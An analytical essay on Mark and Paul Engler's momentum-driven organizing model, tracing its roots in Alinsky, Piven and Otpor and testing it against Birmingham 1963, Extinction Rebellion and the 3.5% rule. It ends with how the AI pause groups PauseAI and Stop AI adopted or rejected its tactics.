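# The Englers' momentum model of mass mobilization and its use by AI pause organizers

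## The Englers' model: its sources and its parts

Momentum-driven organizing is a method of planning mass protest that the brothers Mark and Paul Engler named and set out in *This Is an Uprising* (Nation Books, 2016). The Englers hold that a small, prepared group can provoke the kind of large protest that journalists usually report as spontaneous, or build on one that has already begun. The group can then raise the pressure with disciplined nonviolent action and keep many of the people who turn up. The climate movement Extinction Rebellion built itself on the method from 2018. PauseAI wants a treaty to halt development of the most capable AI systems until developers can build them safely. In 2026 its leaders cited the book when they explained how a movement could win that halt.

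Mark Engler is a writer in Philadelphia and sits on the editorial board of *Dissent* magazine. Paul Engler has worked as an organizer and trainer for more than two decades and founded the Center for the Working Poor in Los Angeles. A revised tenth-anniversary edition of their book *This Is an Uprising* came out in early 2026, with new material on #MeToo, the protests over race and climate, and the resistance to Donald Trump.

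Paul Engler was already teaching the method when he and his brother published their book, the history that supports it, and this may have influenced how they picked their cases. According to VICE's *These Activists Are Training Every Movement That Matters* (2019), he got to know Carlos Saavedra at a 2013 symposium on organizing, and in 2014 they and several other organizers began running workshops under the name Momentum. Saavedra had moved from Peru to Boston at twelve and, as the online magazine Waging Nonviolence (2014) reported, later coordinated United We Dream, a national network that campaigns for undocumented young people. By 2019 Momentum had trained more than 1,500 activists in at least 30 states, including people in the Sunrise Movement, which pushed the Green New Deal into national politics.

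### Organizations against disruption

The Englers built their model to settle an old argument among American organizers. Saul Alinsky, who started organizing in Chicago in the 1930s, represents the slower approach, which the Englers call structure-based organizing. Engler and Engler write in *Would Saul Alinsky Break His Own Rules?* that he would not hire an organizer for a neighborhood until he had raised at least two years' salary. The organizer worked through churches and looked for small fights that residents could win, such as getting a stop sign at a dangerous corner. Alinsky's first group, in the district behind the meatpacking plants, took credit for street repairs, regular garbage collection and lunches for 1,400 children. He distrusted mass movements, and in 1965, plainly with Martin Luther King in mind, he said that "periodic mass euphoria around a charismatic leader is not an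 organization."

The sociologist Frances Fox Piven took nearly the opposite view. For *Poor People's Movements* (1977), she and Richard Cloward studied the unemployed of the early Depression, the industrial strikers of the later 1930s, the Southern civil rights movement, and the welfare-rights campaign of the 1960s and 1970s. They concluded that people without money or access win concessions by refusing to play their usual part, which stops factories and overwhelms welfare offices. They also concluded that formal organizations tend to get in the way, because leaders avoid risk to keep the organization alive and, having some access to officials, overrate what that access will bring. Piven and Cloward found that union leaders mostly worked to limit the strikes of the 1930s.

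Piven and Cloward also thought that organizers do not create protest, as the Englers point out in Truthout's *Can Frances Fox Piven's Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* In their view, protest grows out of large changes in society and fades fast, which leaves activists little to do except wait. The Englers answer this problem with the pair's own defense of King. Piven and Cloward conceded that his Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) did not build lasting local groups, but argued that it deliberately set off disruptions that the federal government had to answer. If King's staff could do that on purpose, then mobilizing is a skill that people can learn.

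Otpor (Serbian for "resistance") is the Englers' best example of a group that had both halves. A few dozen young activists founded it in 1998 to remove Slobodan Milošević, who fell from power in October 2000. Progress Pond's *This Is An Uprising*, a post in a blog series on the book, quotes the Englers' description of Otpor as "decentralized yet carefully structured." Otpor rotated its spokespeople so that none became a celebrity, and local teams acted independently within set limits. Its founders planned a sequence: small acts of defiance, a call for elections, a single opposition candidate, a get-out-the-vote drive, monitoring of the count, and mass noncooperation up to a general strike if Milošević refused to go. According to a Momentum guide reproduced in Movement Metrics Research's *Overview*, Paul Engler brought Ivan Marovic, one of Otpor's leaders, to a 2006 training for immigrant-rights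 organizers that the young Saavedra attended.

### The model in working order

The first step is front-loading, in which the founders settle the movement's story, strategy and structure before the public has heard of it. The Englers call this package the movement's DNA because every local group copies it. In a surge, groups form faster than any headquarters could supervise them, so they need this shared package from the start to keep working toward the same goals. The Englers conclude that a movement without a central hierarchy often needs stricter rules than one with a hierarchy, though many activists would resist that conclusion.

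Then a trigger event has to put the issue in front of the public. It may come from outside the movement, like an industrial accident or a police killing, or the movement may stage it. Most such events don't lead to mass mobilization. In an article for Waging Nonviolence, the Englers retell a story about Nicholas von Hoffman, Alinsky's lieutenant, who went to a Chicago rally after a lynching in Mississippi and found nobody else there. In the spring of 1961, he booked a church gymnasium for some of the Freedom Riders, the interracial groups who rode buses into the South to challenge segregation and met Klan violence. The crowd filled the hall, the stairs and the sidewalks. That night he told Alinsky they should drop everything, because this was "the moment of the whirlwind." Alinsky agreed, and the Englers took their term from the conversation.

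In the Englers' account, a trigger grows into something larger through escalation, a planned series of actions in which each is more disruptive or demands more sacrifice from participants than the last. Disruption gets attention because it interferes with people's day or an opponent's business, but it also annoys people. Sacrifice helps counter that annoyance because bystanders find it harder to dismiss protesters who accept arrest or injury, and the protesters' families and friends often join in.

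*What Makes Nonviolent Movements Explode?* applies this to Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 encampment against inequality in New York. A year earlier, unions and civil rights groups had brought more than 175,000 people to Washington to march about the same grievances, and the press soon forgot it. Occupy began on September 17 with far fewer people and got almost no newspaper coverage for five days. Much of the escalation that followed came from the police. On September 24 they arrested 80 marchers, and a video of an officer pepper-spraying two women drew over a million views in four days. A week later they arrested some 700 people at the Brooklyn Bridge. On October 5, 15,000 people marched, and by the end of the year Occupy actions around the country had led to about 5,500 arrests.

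Escalation forces people to take sides, which is what the Englers want. Polarization will push some undecided people toward the opposition, but the Englers are betting that more will side with the movement. The Ecologist's *Movement power*, which summarizes a series of training videos by Paul Engler and Saavedra, treats even the losses as a kind of progress because they also mean more engagement with the issue. That claim needs more argument, since engaged opponents can also vote, lobby and donate.

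The gain the Englers are after is active popular support: people who vote on the issue, speak up or take part, as opposed to those who only agree when a pollster calls. Their videos cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's figure of 3.5 percent of the population as the level of active participation a movement needs. They define momentum itself with a small formula:

momentum = number of active supporters × frequency of their mobilization

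By that measure, 10,000 people who turn out once a month equal 2,500 who turn out four times a month. The measure is crude because it counts a permitted march the same as a sit-in, although the Englers' account of disruption and sacrifice depends on the difference between them.

When the product climbs steeply, the result is a moment of the whirlwind. The Englers give it five features:

- Trigger events feed it, usually several in succession, and polarize the public.
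- Most of the new participants come from outside existing organizations. A union can trace each person at its rally back through a phone tree; in a whirlwind, veteran organizers ask who all these people are.
- Action spreads without central direction. After Occupy's organizers called for people to "Occupy Everywhere," more than 1,500 encampments appeared worldwide.
- It ends. Reporters lose interest, participants burn out, and opponents recover from their surprise.
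- Its effects are mostly indirect, so that observers have to follow them for years.

The last of these may well be true, but it makes the model hard to test, because over a long enough period almost any change in the right direction can be credited to a protest.

Because the surge will end, a movement has to turn new recruits into lasting participants. The Englers call this absorption, and their main method for it is mass training. Otpor taught its training course over five consecutive evenings, typically to seven or eight recruits at a time. The recruits became members only after they had planned and carried out their own action at the end of the week. Otpor repeated this process hundreds of times. Paul Engler's standard example of failed absorption is the worldwide march against the Iraq war in 2003, which brought out millions of people but had no way to keep them involved.

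In the model, change finally comes when the institutions that hold up the status quo withdraw their cooperation. Writers on civil resistance call these institutions pillars of support: the police, the army, the courts, business, the churches and the press. Active supporters work inside them or put pressure on them until they stop cooperating. Otpor's victory fits this well, and also shows how much depends on these institutions defecting. Crowds of more than 100,000 had marched against Milošević in the early 1990s and again in 1996–97 without removing him. Waging Nonviolence's *Serbia is once again trying to oust an authoritarian* (2025) attributes the different outcome in 2000 to elites abandoning him, and names defection by the security forces as the strongest single predictor of whether a nonviolent revolution succeeds. Unlike most campaigns, Otpor also had a stolen election, which gave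 police and officials a particular week in which to choose sides.

Two further parts of the model apply to all these steps, and the first is its approach to demands. The model distinguishes instrumental demands, which matter for what they deliver if the other side grants them, like Alinsky's stop sign, from symbolic demands, which matter for what they make people see. The usual example of a symbolic demand is Gandhi's campaign against the British salt tax. The tax raised little revenue, but everyone in India used salt and could feel the injustice. Momentum organizers pick demands mainly for their symbolic force because they believe a large shift in opinion will bring many practical reforms.

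The other is nonviolence, which the Englers defend as strategy and distinguish from moral pacifism. Otpor's founders ruled out arms because Milošević would have slaughtered them. The more general argument follows from the role of sacrifice. Repression helps a movement only while the public sees it as unprovoked, and a few protesters throwing bottles can give the authorities a justification for it. Since local groups act on their own, one group's violence can harm all of them. Nonviolent discipline therefore has to be part of the movement's DNA, and organizers have to train people in it.

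### Birmingham, 1963

Most of these parts are easiest to see in the campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. King's SCLC planned it at a retreat center in Dorchester, Georgia, under the name Project C, for "confrontation." The front-loading included this planning, workshops in nonviolence, and a pledge card for volunteers to sign. The SCLC also had a local partner in the minister Fred Shuttlesworth and his organization.

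Sit-ins and a boycott of downtown stores began on April 3. On April 10 a judge banned further demonstrations. King marched anyway on April 12, Good Friday, and police arrested him and about fifty others. This was standard escalation, but for some weeks it did not work. Adults who could lose their jobs were slow to volunteer for jail, and by the end of April the campaign was running out of people.

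On May 2 the organizers sent in schoolchildren. More than a thousand marched, and police arrested hundreds. The next day Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the police and fire departments, turned fire hoses and dogs on the marchers, and the photographs spread around the world. This was the trigger event, a month into the campaign. Within days well over 2,000 people were in custody and the jails were full. Discipline nearly broke down on May 4. James Bevel, who had recruited the children, saw weapons among the onlookers, borrowed a police bullhorn and sent everyone home.

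Polarization followed quickly. The Kennedy administration, which had wanted the protests to wait, sent a negotiator. Birmingham's merchants were the first pillar to give way because, unlike Connor, they were losing money. On May 10 the two sides announced a settlement under which stores would desegregate their lunch counters, fitting rooms and restrooms in stages and hire some Black staff. The settlement was a modest instrumental gain for one city, and less than the SCLC had asked for, but its symbolic importance was enormous. Over the next ten weeks about 750 demonstrations, very few of them directed by the SCLC, took place in nearly 190 cities, with close to 15,000 arrests. On June 11 President Kennedy announced that he would ask Congress for a civil rights law, which passed in July 1964.

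Absorption is the part of the model that fits the SCLC least well. From 1961 the SCLC ran week-long citizenship schools at Dorchester, which sent local activists home to train others, but these predated the surge and resembled Alinsky's approach to organizing. Critics complained that King's staff moved from city to city and left residents to deal with the aftermath. Churches, student groups and other organizations took in many of the newcomers, which suggests that a whirlwind may need a wider set of groups around it more than it needs its own training program.

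In September 1963 King's circle met again at Dorchester, where his aide Wyatt Walker presented the lessons of Birmingham as a plan called "How to Crack a Hard Core City." It called for detailed planning and for enough tension to create a crisis. *We Need to Consciously Spark, Amplify and Harness Mass Protest* takes Walker's talk as evidence that uprising is a craft. The talk is good evidence that the organizers thought so, but their organization, SCLC, had already tried mass arrests in Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and 1962 and failed. Albany's police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had his officers arrest people politely and spread the prisoners among neighboring jails. SCLC planned better in Birmingham, but it was also luckier in its opponents. James Farmer, who organized the Freedom Rides, acknowledged that his group was "counting on the bigots in the South to do our work for us."

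### Can organizers make a whirlwind?

The book makes three claims about whirlwinds: they are less rare than they seem, harnessing the ones that arise unprompted takes skill, and activists who escalate nonviolently can sometimes set off their own. Many people would accept the first two. The third makes the model a plan, though a single failure wouldn't disprove it, since the claim is only that escalation sometimes works.

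The most careful academic study of the idea, Piñeros Shields's peer-reviewed article *Spontaneity during moments of the whirlwind* (*Interface*, 2026), bears on the second claim. It examines the protest at Boston's Logan Airport on January 28, 2017, the day after President Trump barred travelers from seven Muslim-majority countries. Protesters went to more than fifty airports that weekend, and in Boston the immigrant-rights group Movimiento Cosecha took charge. Piñeros Shields obtained 620 messages from the private chat of 18 of its organizers, used them as prompts in a group interview with eight leaders five weeks later, and checked both against the group's live video.

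The organizers had planned a party for that evening. They spent most of the day deciding whether to go to the terminal instead, worried that nobody would come and that a mainly Latino group had no business leading a protest about Muslims. At about 4:30 they called off the party. When they arrived at 6:30, they found at least a dozen people with signs trying to start a chant. They borrowed a microphone, taught the crowd songs and call-and-response, and ran the program for three and a half hours. Two organizers stalled the police until the crowd was too big to remove; the organizers estimated it at more than 2,000. When Senator Elizabeth Warren arrived, they let her speak, then took back the megaphone and recited one of Cosecha's fourteen founding principles, that it does not dance with political parties. Late in the evening they secured the release of the last detained traveler by negotiating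 with the mayor, and sent everyone home.

Piñeros Shields concludes that organization and spontaneity worked together, because principles settled in advance let tired people make quick decisions without a meeting. This matches what the Englers say about front-loading, and it is the best evidence for any single part of the model. But the account covers one night at one airport, relies largely on the organizers' own memories, and includes no comparison to an airport where nobody had prepared. The crowd would probably have come anyway, and a judge in New York blocked the deportations in a case the American Civil Liberties Union had brought. The article does not follow the newcomers afterward, so it cannot show absorption. Cosecha is not an independent test either, since VICE lists it among the groups with ties to Momentum, and one of its founders wrote in the chat that morning that the ban would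 be "a major trigger event." Piñeros Shields also notes, awkwardly for the model, that Trump opened his second term in 2025 with a flurry of executive orders and almost no sudden protest followed at first.

The evidence on whether organizers can start a whirlwind comes mostly from the Englers' own cases, which they seem to have chosen largely by outcome. In an extract from the book, Engler and Engler (2016) write that disruption, sacrifice and escalation recur "in uprisings that steal the spotlight." That may be true, but studying only those uprisings cannot show how often the same ingredients produce nothing. The ingredients are also not always present in the successes. The Englers count the 2017 Women's March as a whirlwind, though it was an orderly march on a Saturday. They also count the immigrant marches of 2006. Momentum's guide says Paul Engler used Otpor's method to help mobilize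 those marches, while the brothers' later article gives much of the credit for the turnout to Spanish-language radio, especially two rival Los Angeles disc jockeys.

The Englers come closest to showing how often their method works when they compare Occupy with the big, well-funded efforts of 2010 and 2011 that failed to catch on. The comparison helps because it includes failures, but those efforts were conventional and avoided serious disruption, so they show only that marches and coalitions can fail. A better test would look for groups that prepared, disrupted, went to jail and were still ignored. The Englers do say that few groups take such risks, which would explain why whirlwinds are uncommon even if the method is sound, and they accept that conditions outside an organizer's control matter too. Neither point gives a success rate. The nearest available figures are for nonviolent campaigns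 in general, which have succeeded less often since about 2010.

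## Extinction Rebellion's use of the model

Extinction Rebellion is about the closest anyone has come to deliberately testing the Englers' model. Its founders wrote down their plan before they launched, and they launched two years after the book came out, so the Englers could not have chosen the case for its outcome. But it is only one case, and the founders combined the model with other ideas.

Extinction Rebellion grew out of Rising Up, a loose set of British environmental and anti-roads activists. From early 2016, about twenty at a time met for six weekends over two years, mostly in one another's homes. The fullest account is The Ecologist's *Lessons from Extinction Rebellion*, a 2024 series by Douglas Rogers, who joined a few days after the launch and writes as a sympathizer. Rogers traces the American influence to a 2017 training run by Carlos Saavedra, Paul Engler's partner in Momentum.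 Gail Bradbrook, one of the founders, attended it and has called the momentum model "the bible." Roger Hallam, an organic farmer and another founder, names a different "key text," *Blueprint for Revolution* (2015), by Srdja Popovic and Matthew Miller.

Bradbrook and Hallam disagree less than it seems. Popovic's book and the Englers' method both draw on his work with Otpor, so the two founders had learned many of the same lessons from Serbia through different sources. Rogers thinks Engler and Saavedra mattered more. There is decent evidence for this, since Rising Up's seven-page strategy document cites them and adopts their ideas about pillars of support, polarization and distributed organizing.

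Hallam and Robin Boardman, who ran the early outreach, also used *Rules for Revolutionaries*, a book by Becky Bond and Zack Exley about the volunteer operation in Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. The demand that governments declare a climate emergency came from activists and psychologists in Australia and the United States, who had pressed for such declarations through the 2010s, as Carvalho and Gardner recount in *Extinction Rebellion*. Bradbrook called one of the Australian activists to ask if she could use a talk the activist had given.

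Extinction Rebellion's founders acknowledged Momentum's influence in writing. The second of the ten principles in the group's *Our Principles and Values* sets the mission as "mobilising 3.5% of the population to achieve system change" and names "momentum-driven organising" as a way to do it. A note citing Erica Chenoweth adds that no regime in the twentieth century withstood an uprising with the active participation of "up to 3.5%" of the population. The words "up to" present the figure as a maximum when it was a minimum, an early example of the group's loose use of it.

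### From the first talks to "We Quit"

Front-loading took most of the two years. Hallam proposed a national campaign in January 2018, but Bradbrook and another founder, Stu Basden, wanted more time to refine the principles. In April the group agreed to "go for broke." Its artists then settled on a symbol, a typeface, a palette and a style guide, so banners made by strangers in different towns would match.

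Hallam and Boardman spread this package through a 50-minute lecture given around England and Wales. It covered climate science and the history of civil disobedience, with a two-minute pause for people to take in how they felt. By their count, an average of half the audience said they would help organize, 30 percent said they would risk arrest and 10 percent said they would go to prison. From these figures they projected that they could launch by mid-autumn. However, pledges made at the end of a frightening talk are weak evidence, and Boardman was mostly recruiting people already fed up with Greenpeace, the Green Party and similar groups.

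Two outside events then helped a great deal. In October 2018 the UN's climate science panel published an unusually stark report. The *Guardian* columnist George Monbiot also mentioned the coming launch in an article. Sanders shared it, and sign-ups went from about 100 to several hundred. On Facebook, 500 people registered for the launch in Parliament Square on October 31. Organizers normally expect half of those who register to come, but Rogers reports that more than 1,000 people came. The crowd voted on the spot to move into the road, and police arrested fifteen people.

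On Saturday, November 17, the group occupied five bridges in central London. Organizers assigned each region a bridge, and buses arrived that morning from all over England and Wales. The Manchester team waited in a café for the signal to block Waterloo Bridge, then came out to find that a crowd of newcomers had already blocked it. The Ecologist's *How Extinction Rebellion 'reaped a whirlwind'* gives no count of the crowd or the arrests. Hallam then tried to escalate with "swarming," brief roadblocks that moved around the city. Drivers were furious, the press showed little interest, and the group dropped the tactic. It had already set April 15, 2019, as the date of its next big action, so the local groups that formed over the winter could prepare for it without debating strategy.

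That April the group occupied parts of central London for two weeks. Protesters occupied four sites, disrupted a train line and demonstrated at Heathrow, and police made more than 1,000 arrests, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Activists in at least 34 other countries held events at the same time.

In the Englers' account, most people in a whirlwind come from outside existing organizations, but it isn't clear that this was true in London. Carvalho and Gardner describe a significant portion of the crowd as new to activism, citing a survey in which nearly three-quarters had been to ten demonstrations or fewer, but someone who has been to eight is hardly new. Doherty and Heyes, in *What Now for Extinction Rebellion?*, spoke to over 600 protesters on the first day and found that at most a handful were at their first demonstration. First-day crowds probably include a disproportionate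 number of committed people, but Extinction Rebellion still seems to have been better at bringing back occasional protesters than at reaching people who had never protested.

The October 2019 actions were larger and spread to more than 60 cities. Du Cann writes in *Extinction Rebellion Is Creating a New Narrative of the Climate Crisis* that London police arrested over 1,700 people in ten days and banned the protests in the second week, but the protests continued.

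A few months later the pandemic stopped mass demonstrations, and the group moved its organizing online, with results that Rogers calls disastrous. In a statement headed "We Quit," posted on December 31, 2022, Extinction Rebellion (2023) announced that it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic" and put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks." It asked for 100,000 people at Parliament on April 21, 2023, for what its New York chapter called the group's biggest mobilization yet. The 3.5 percent in the group's second principle would be about 2.3 million people in a country of roughly 67 million, more than twenty times that target.

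### What the group can take credit for

Growth is the result most clearly attributable to Extinction Rebellion. It had more than 485 local groups in over 60 countries by October 2019, and by 2024 it listed more than 1,000 in over 80 countries. These counts don't show how many groups still meet, but the organization clearly expanded very fast in its first year.

Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency on May 1, 2019, is much harder to attribute to one campaign. It met Extinction Rebellion's first demand and came within days of the April occupation. An open letter in Common Dreams (2019) directly linked the declaration to the occupation. But over two million young people had walked out of school in a global strike that March, and more than seven million took part that September. The two campaigns also overlapped. Greta Thunberg, whose protest outside the Swedish parliament inspired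 the strikes, spoke at Extinction Rebellion's launch.

Scholars differ on how much credit Extinction Rebellion deserves for the climate emergency declarations. Carvalho and Gardner write that Britain, Ireland, France, Canada and others made their declarations in the wake of Extinction Rebellion's activities. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, treats both the campaign for emergency declarations and the school strikes as alternatives to Extinction Rebellion's strategy, and thinks the strikes were probably the most successful climate activism of that year. The April protests may well have brought the British declaration forward, but there is little basis for a stronger claim, since no comparable country had only the strikes or only Extinction Rebellion's protests.

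Extinction Rebellion's effect on public concern is also hard to isolate. Farrer, Doyle and Smith (2023) note in *Goals, Strategies, and Tactics* that researchers credit it with making climate change a more prominent issue, but together with groups like Fridays for Future, the school strikers' network. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, a journal article, provides some more direct support for an effect, or at least evidence that the disruption didn't simply put people off.

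Extinction Rebellion's policy record is poor by its own standard. It demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, which did not happen. It also demanded a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen body whose decisions would guide the government's climate policy. In its "We Quit" statement, the group conceded that "very little has changed."

### Where the plan broke down

Absorption was weak from the start. After the launch, meetings overflowed into the street while a handful of organizers tried to collect contact details and find roles for newcomers, who did best if they could direct themselves. Otpor had trained its recruits for a week before they joined. Extinction Rebellion's lecture covered why to rebel and how civil disobedience worked, but Paul Engler later pointed out to its strategists that it left out the movement's structure. Rogers also blames the Sanders book, which taught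 the founders to mobilize large numbers of people quickly but did little for the slower work of building local groups. The founders also hadn't expected to need much structure. Bradbrook says Extinction Rebellion "was a campaign of Rising Up" that turned into a movement while they were running it.

The founders also disagreed about what the actions were for. On the day of the bridges, Hallam wanted enough arrests to fill the police stations, and he complained to a police liaison officer that they were happening too slowly. He then learned that the crowds from the other bridges had gone to Parliament Square to finish the day together. Tiana Jacout, the festival producer who designed much of the event, wanted to turn roads into places where people could enjoy themselves. A strategy forum later ruled that any action must serve at least one of three aims: showing a better world, building the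 movement or causing disruption. The rule let everyone carry on without settling the disagreement, which Rogers says eventually did serious damage. Former members later started groups including Just Stop Oil and Insulate Britain, and Rogers traces Just Stop Oil to the failed swarming.

Part of this dispute came from a difference between the Englers' theory and Hallam's. The Englers want disruption to win active popular support. Farrer and colleagues argue that Extinction Rebellion's distinctive idea was to make the status quo too difficult to maintain, by blocking roads and filling cells, whether or not voters approved. Their survey of members had a low response rate, but the group's conduct fits this description: 67.6 percent of its press-reported actions through 2019 were confrontational, compared with 50.5 percent for other British environmental groups from 2015 on. Extinction Rebellion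 never had nearly enough people to make a city unworkable, so it needed public sympathy, which is harder to win by blocking commuters.

By design, anyone who follows Extinction Rebellion's ten principles may act in its name. This let the movement spread without permission from London, but it also meant that nobody had the authority to settle what the name stood for. Carvalho and Gardner find that local chapters worked by consensus, while the center sometimes put efficiency ahead of democracy. The Englers had warned that a movement without a hierarchy needs stricter shared rules, but Extinction Rebellion's rules, though firm on nonviolence, were vague about how to make decisions.

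The police treated Extinction Rebellion with more restraint than Birmingham's police had shown King's campaign. Rogers remembers the early relationship as friendly, and attributes the restraint to earlier outrage over the policing of a climate camp and the killing of Ian Tomlinson in 2009. This looks more like Albany, where polite arrests had defeated King's campaign, and it left the group with many arrests but few shocking pictures. When activists delivered flowers to a police station as a courtesy, they also alienated people of color who had experienced aggressive policing. Tougher treatment came later, much of it through legislation in 2022, which restricted protest without producing a single dramatic confrontation.

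### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled the data behind the rule, which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it fully reached its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

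Chenoweth arrived at the 3.5 percent figure later, after returning to the data to prepare for a workshop with activists, and a 2013 TED talk made it famous. The Commons Library, an online library for activists, explains that the figure measures participation at a single peak event, usually a mass demonstration. In the original data, no campaign that reached 3.5 percent of the population failed.

Extinction Rebellion presented this pattern as a certainty. Its American branch wrote that the research shows "conclusively" that governments facing such numbers "inevitably concede or collapse." The group also gave lower figures for the threshold. Speaker's notes for the lecture put it at 1 to 3 percent, and Bradbrook told an interviewer it was between 1 and 3.4 percent.

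Matthews, a member of Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand, argues that the group took findings about toppling governments and applied them to changing policy in a liberal democracy. The data include no nonviolent campaign from Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, and none that sought a change of policy from a liberal democracy. The two situations are also likely to differ because an autocrat facing a mass movement has few options besides repression, and repression can break an already fragile hold on power. An elected government can grant part of what protesters want, give their leaders a role, steer them into consultations or confine them to harmless kinds of protest.

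This takes away the group's evidence but doesn't show that mass disruption fails in democracies. Matthews doesn't claim that it does, and offers no comparable data for the alternatives, which include lobbying and direct action against fossil fuel companies. In New Zealand, an estimated 170,000 people joined the climate strike on September 27, 2019, almost exactly 3.5 percent of the population, and Greenpeace's local branch announced that this was enough to change the world. But the 3.5 percent rule is based on campaigns to bring down governments or redraw borders, so it can't be used to predict what a climate strike of that size would achieve.

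Chenoweth had said in a 2016 radio interview, before Extinction Rebellion existed, that nobody yet knew whether the findings carried over to reform campaigns in democracies. In April 2020, Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* added several more cautions:

- The figure describes past movements, and reaching it without a broader public following guarantees nothing.
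- Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak.
- Organization, leadership and staying power probably matter as much as size, and often come first.
- Most nonviolent mass movements that won did so with less than 3.5 percent.

Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) adds Brunei as a second exception. Chenoweth has also warned that the campaigns in the data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, so nobody knows whether it holds for movements that aim for 3.5 percent. Rupert Read, an Extinction Rebellion spokesman, made a similar point to members in December 2019. He said that the movements that passed 3.5 percent had been trying to speak to their whole country, and that the turnout followed from this.

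The broader finding that nonviolence usually beats violence is less certain than its fame suggests. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the original regressions and found that adding one failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, overturn the main result. Historians and reporters are also most likely to miss campaigns of this kind. This probably affects the 3.5% rule itself less, since a protest by one person in thirty is hard to overlook.

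Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) reports that their success rate peaked at 65 percent in the 1990s and fell below 34 percent after 2010. Chenoweth's research group, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, says about 90 percent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, but doesn't explain how it counted. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements for relying too much on street demonstrations and online organizing and too little on strikes, and for more often having a violent fringe. Chenoweth recommends planning and training before the crowds arrive, which is close to what the Englers call front-loading.

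Some defenses of Extinction Rebellion don't depend on the 3.5% rule. Rogers calls the six months after the launch one of the most successful social movement campaigns in British history, and Extinction Rebellion NYC's *RESPONSE TO XR UK'S 'WE QUIT' ANNOUNCEMENT* credits large-scale disruption with a key role in raising awareness of the crisis. Matthews anticipates another defense, that the group worked as a radical flank, meaning that its extreme tactics made moderate climate groups look reasonable and helped them win concessions. This is plausible, and it would explain how a group could change public debate while missing nearly all its targets. But the founders planned to force the government to meet their demands, and research on radical flanks mostly finds gains for the moderates.

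## What PauseAI and Stop AI took from the model

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Holly Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US, a separate organization. The two organizations fell out publicly around the start of September 2026, when PauseAI disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US in an email that readers discuss in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

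Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI allows only legal protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI says the split happened because its leaders would not let the two men take illegal direct action, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

PauseAI's leaders cite the Englers but refuse to use most of their tactics. Stop AI's organizers use several of those tactics, but none of the organizers is known to have cited the Englers.

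### Five conditions for a pause

The citation appears in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 post and funding appeal by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes. Fournes, a former AI engineer, is PauseAI's chief executive.

Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing. Acting would use up political capital, and none of her constituents has ever written to her about it. They say they met such a politician in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with their position but asked for more public support. They see PauseAI's job as supplying that support from constituents. This is close to what the Englers call active popular support, although da Rui and Fournes take the idea from the sociologist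 Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

They want a treaty that stops the training of the most capable systems, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. They think this requires five conditions:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
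3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusing unattractive;
4. a technical and governance framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

PauseAI tries to build a public mandate, political will and the capacity to respond to events. It mostly leaves persuading elites and designing a treaty to scientists and policy organizations.

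Da Rui and Fournes draw on the Englers for their fifth condition. They write that a single event can set off a "moment of the whirlwind," a short period when the politically impossible becomes achievable, but only for a movement "already built and waiting to seize it." They think a pause will almost certainly need such an event.

This idea is narrower than the book's. The Englers believe that organizers can sometimes start a whirlwind by escalating, which is the weakest claim in their model. Da Rui and Fournes don't rely on it, because they list whirlwinds among the things they don't control and can only prepare for. But PauseAI hopes to get a treaty out of a brief opening, while the Englers expect a whirlwind's effects to be mostly slow and indirect. The other four conditions are supposed to make a treaty possible, because a draft agreement and several willing governments would already be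 in place. Without those, the model gives little reason to expect a treaty from a surge of protest.

The whirlwind also seems to be a recent addition to PauseAI's thinking. Da Rui and Fournes refer readers to the group's website for a fuller version of their model, but as of May 2026 PauseAI's *Theory of Change* included no trigger events and did not mention the Englers. It listed two routes to a pause, either a treaty or a halt by one of the companies that dominate the supply of AI chips, such as Nvidia or the Dutch machine maker ASML. Members were to work towards these by recruiting, protesting, lobbying and informing the public.

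### What PauseAI added and what it refused

Much of the rest of the post's theory comes from other writers, including Bill Moyer, an American movement strategist who held that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens make concern about the issue normal, Change Agents organize them, Reformers work inside institutions, and Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes choose the Change Agent role for PauseAI and reject the Rebel role. They hold protests to show how large and serious their constituency is, and want those protests to look mainstream.

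That removes what is supposed to be the main mechanism in the Englers' model, escalation through disruption and sacrifice. It also removes polarization, which da Rui and Fournes list among the ways a movement can fail. Their reason follows from the politician in Brussels. Fournes used to work in finance, where fund managers lose their clients if they lose money alone, but not if everyone else loses money too. He thinks politicians face the same incentive, so a large and respectable movement makes it safer for them to voice a concern they already have. A movement known for blocking roads might make it riskier.

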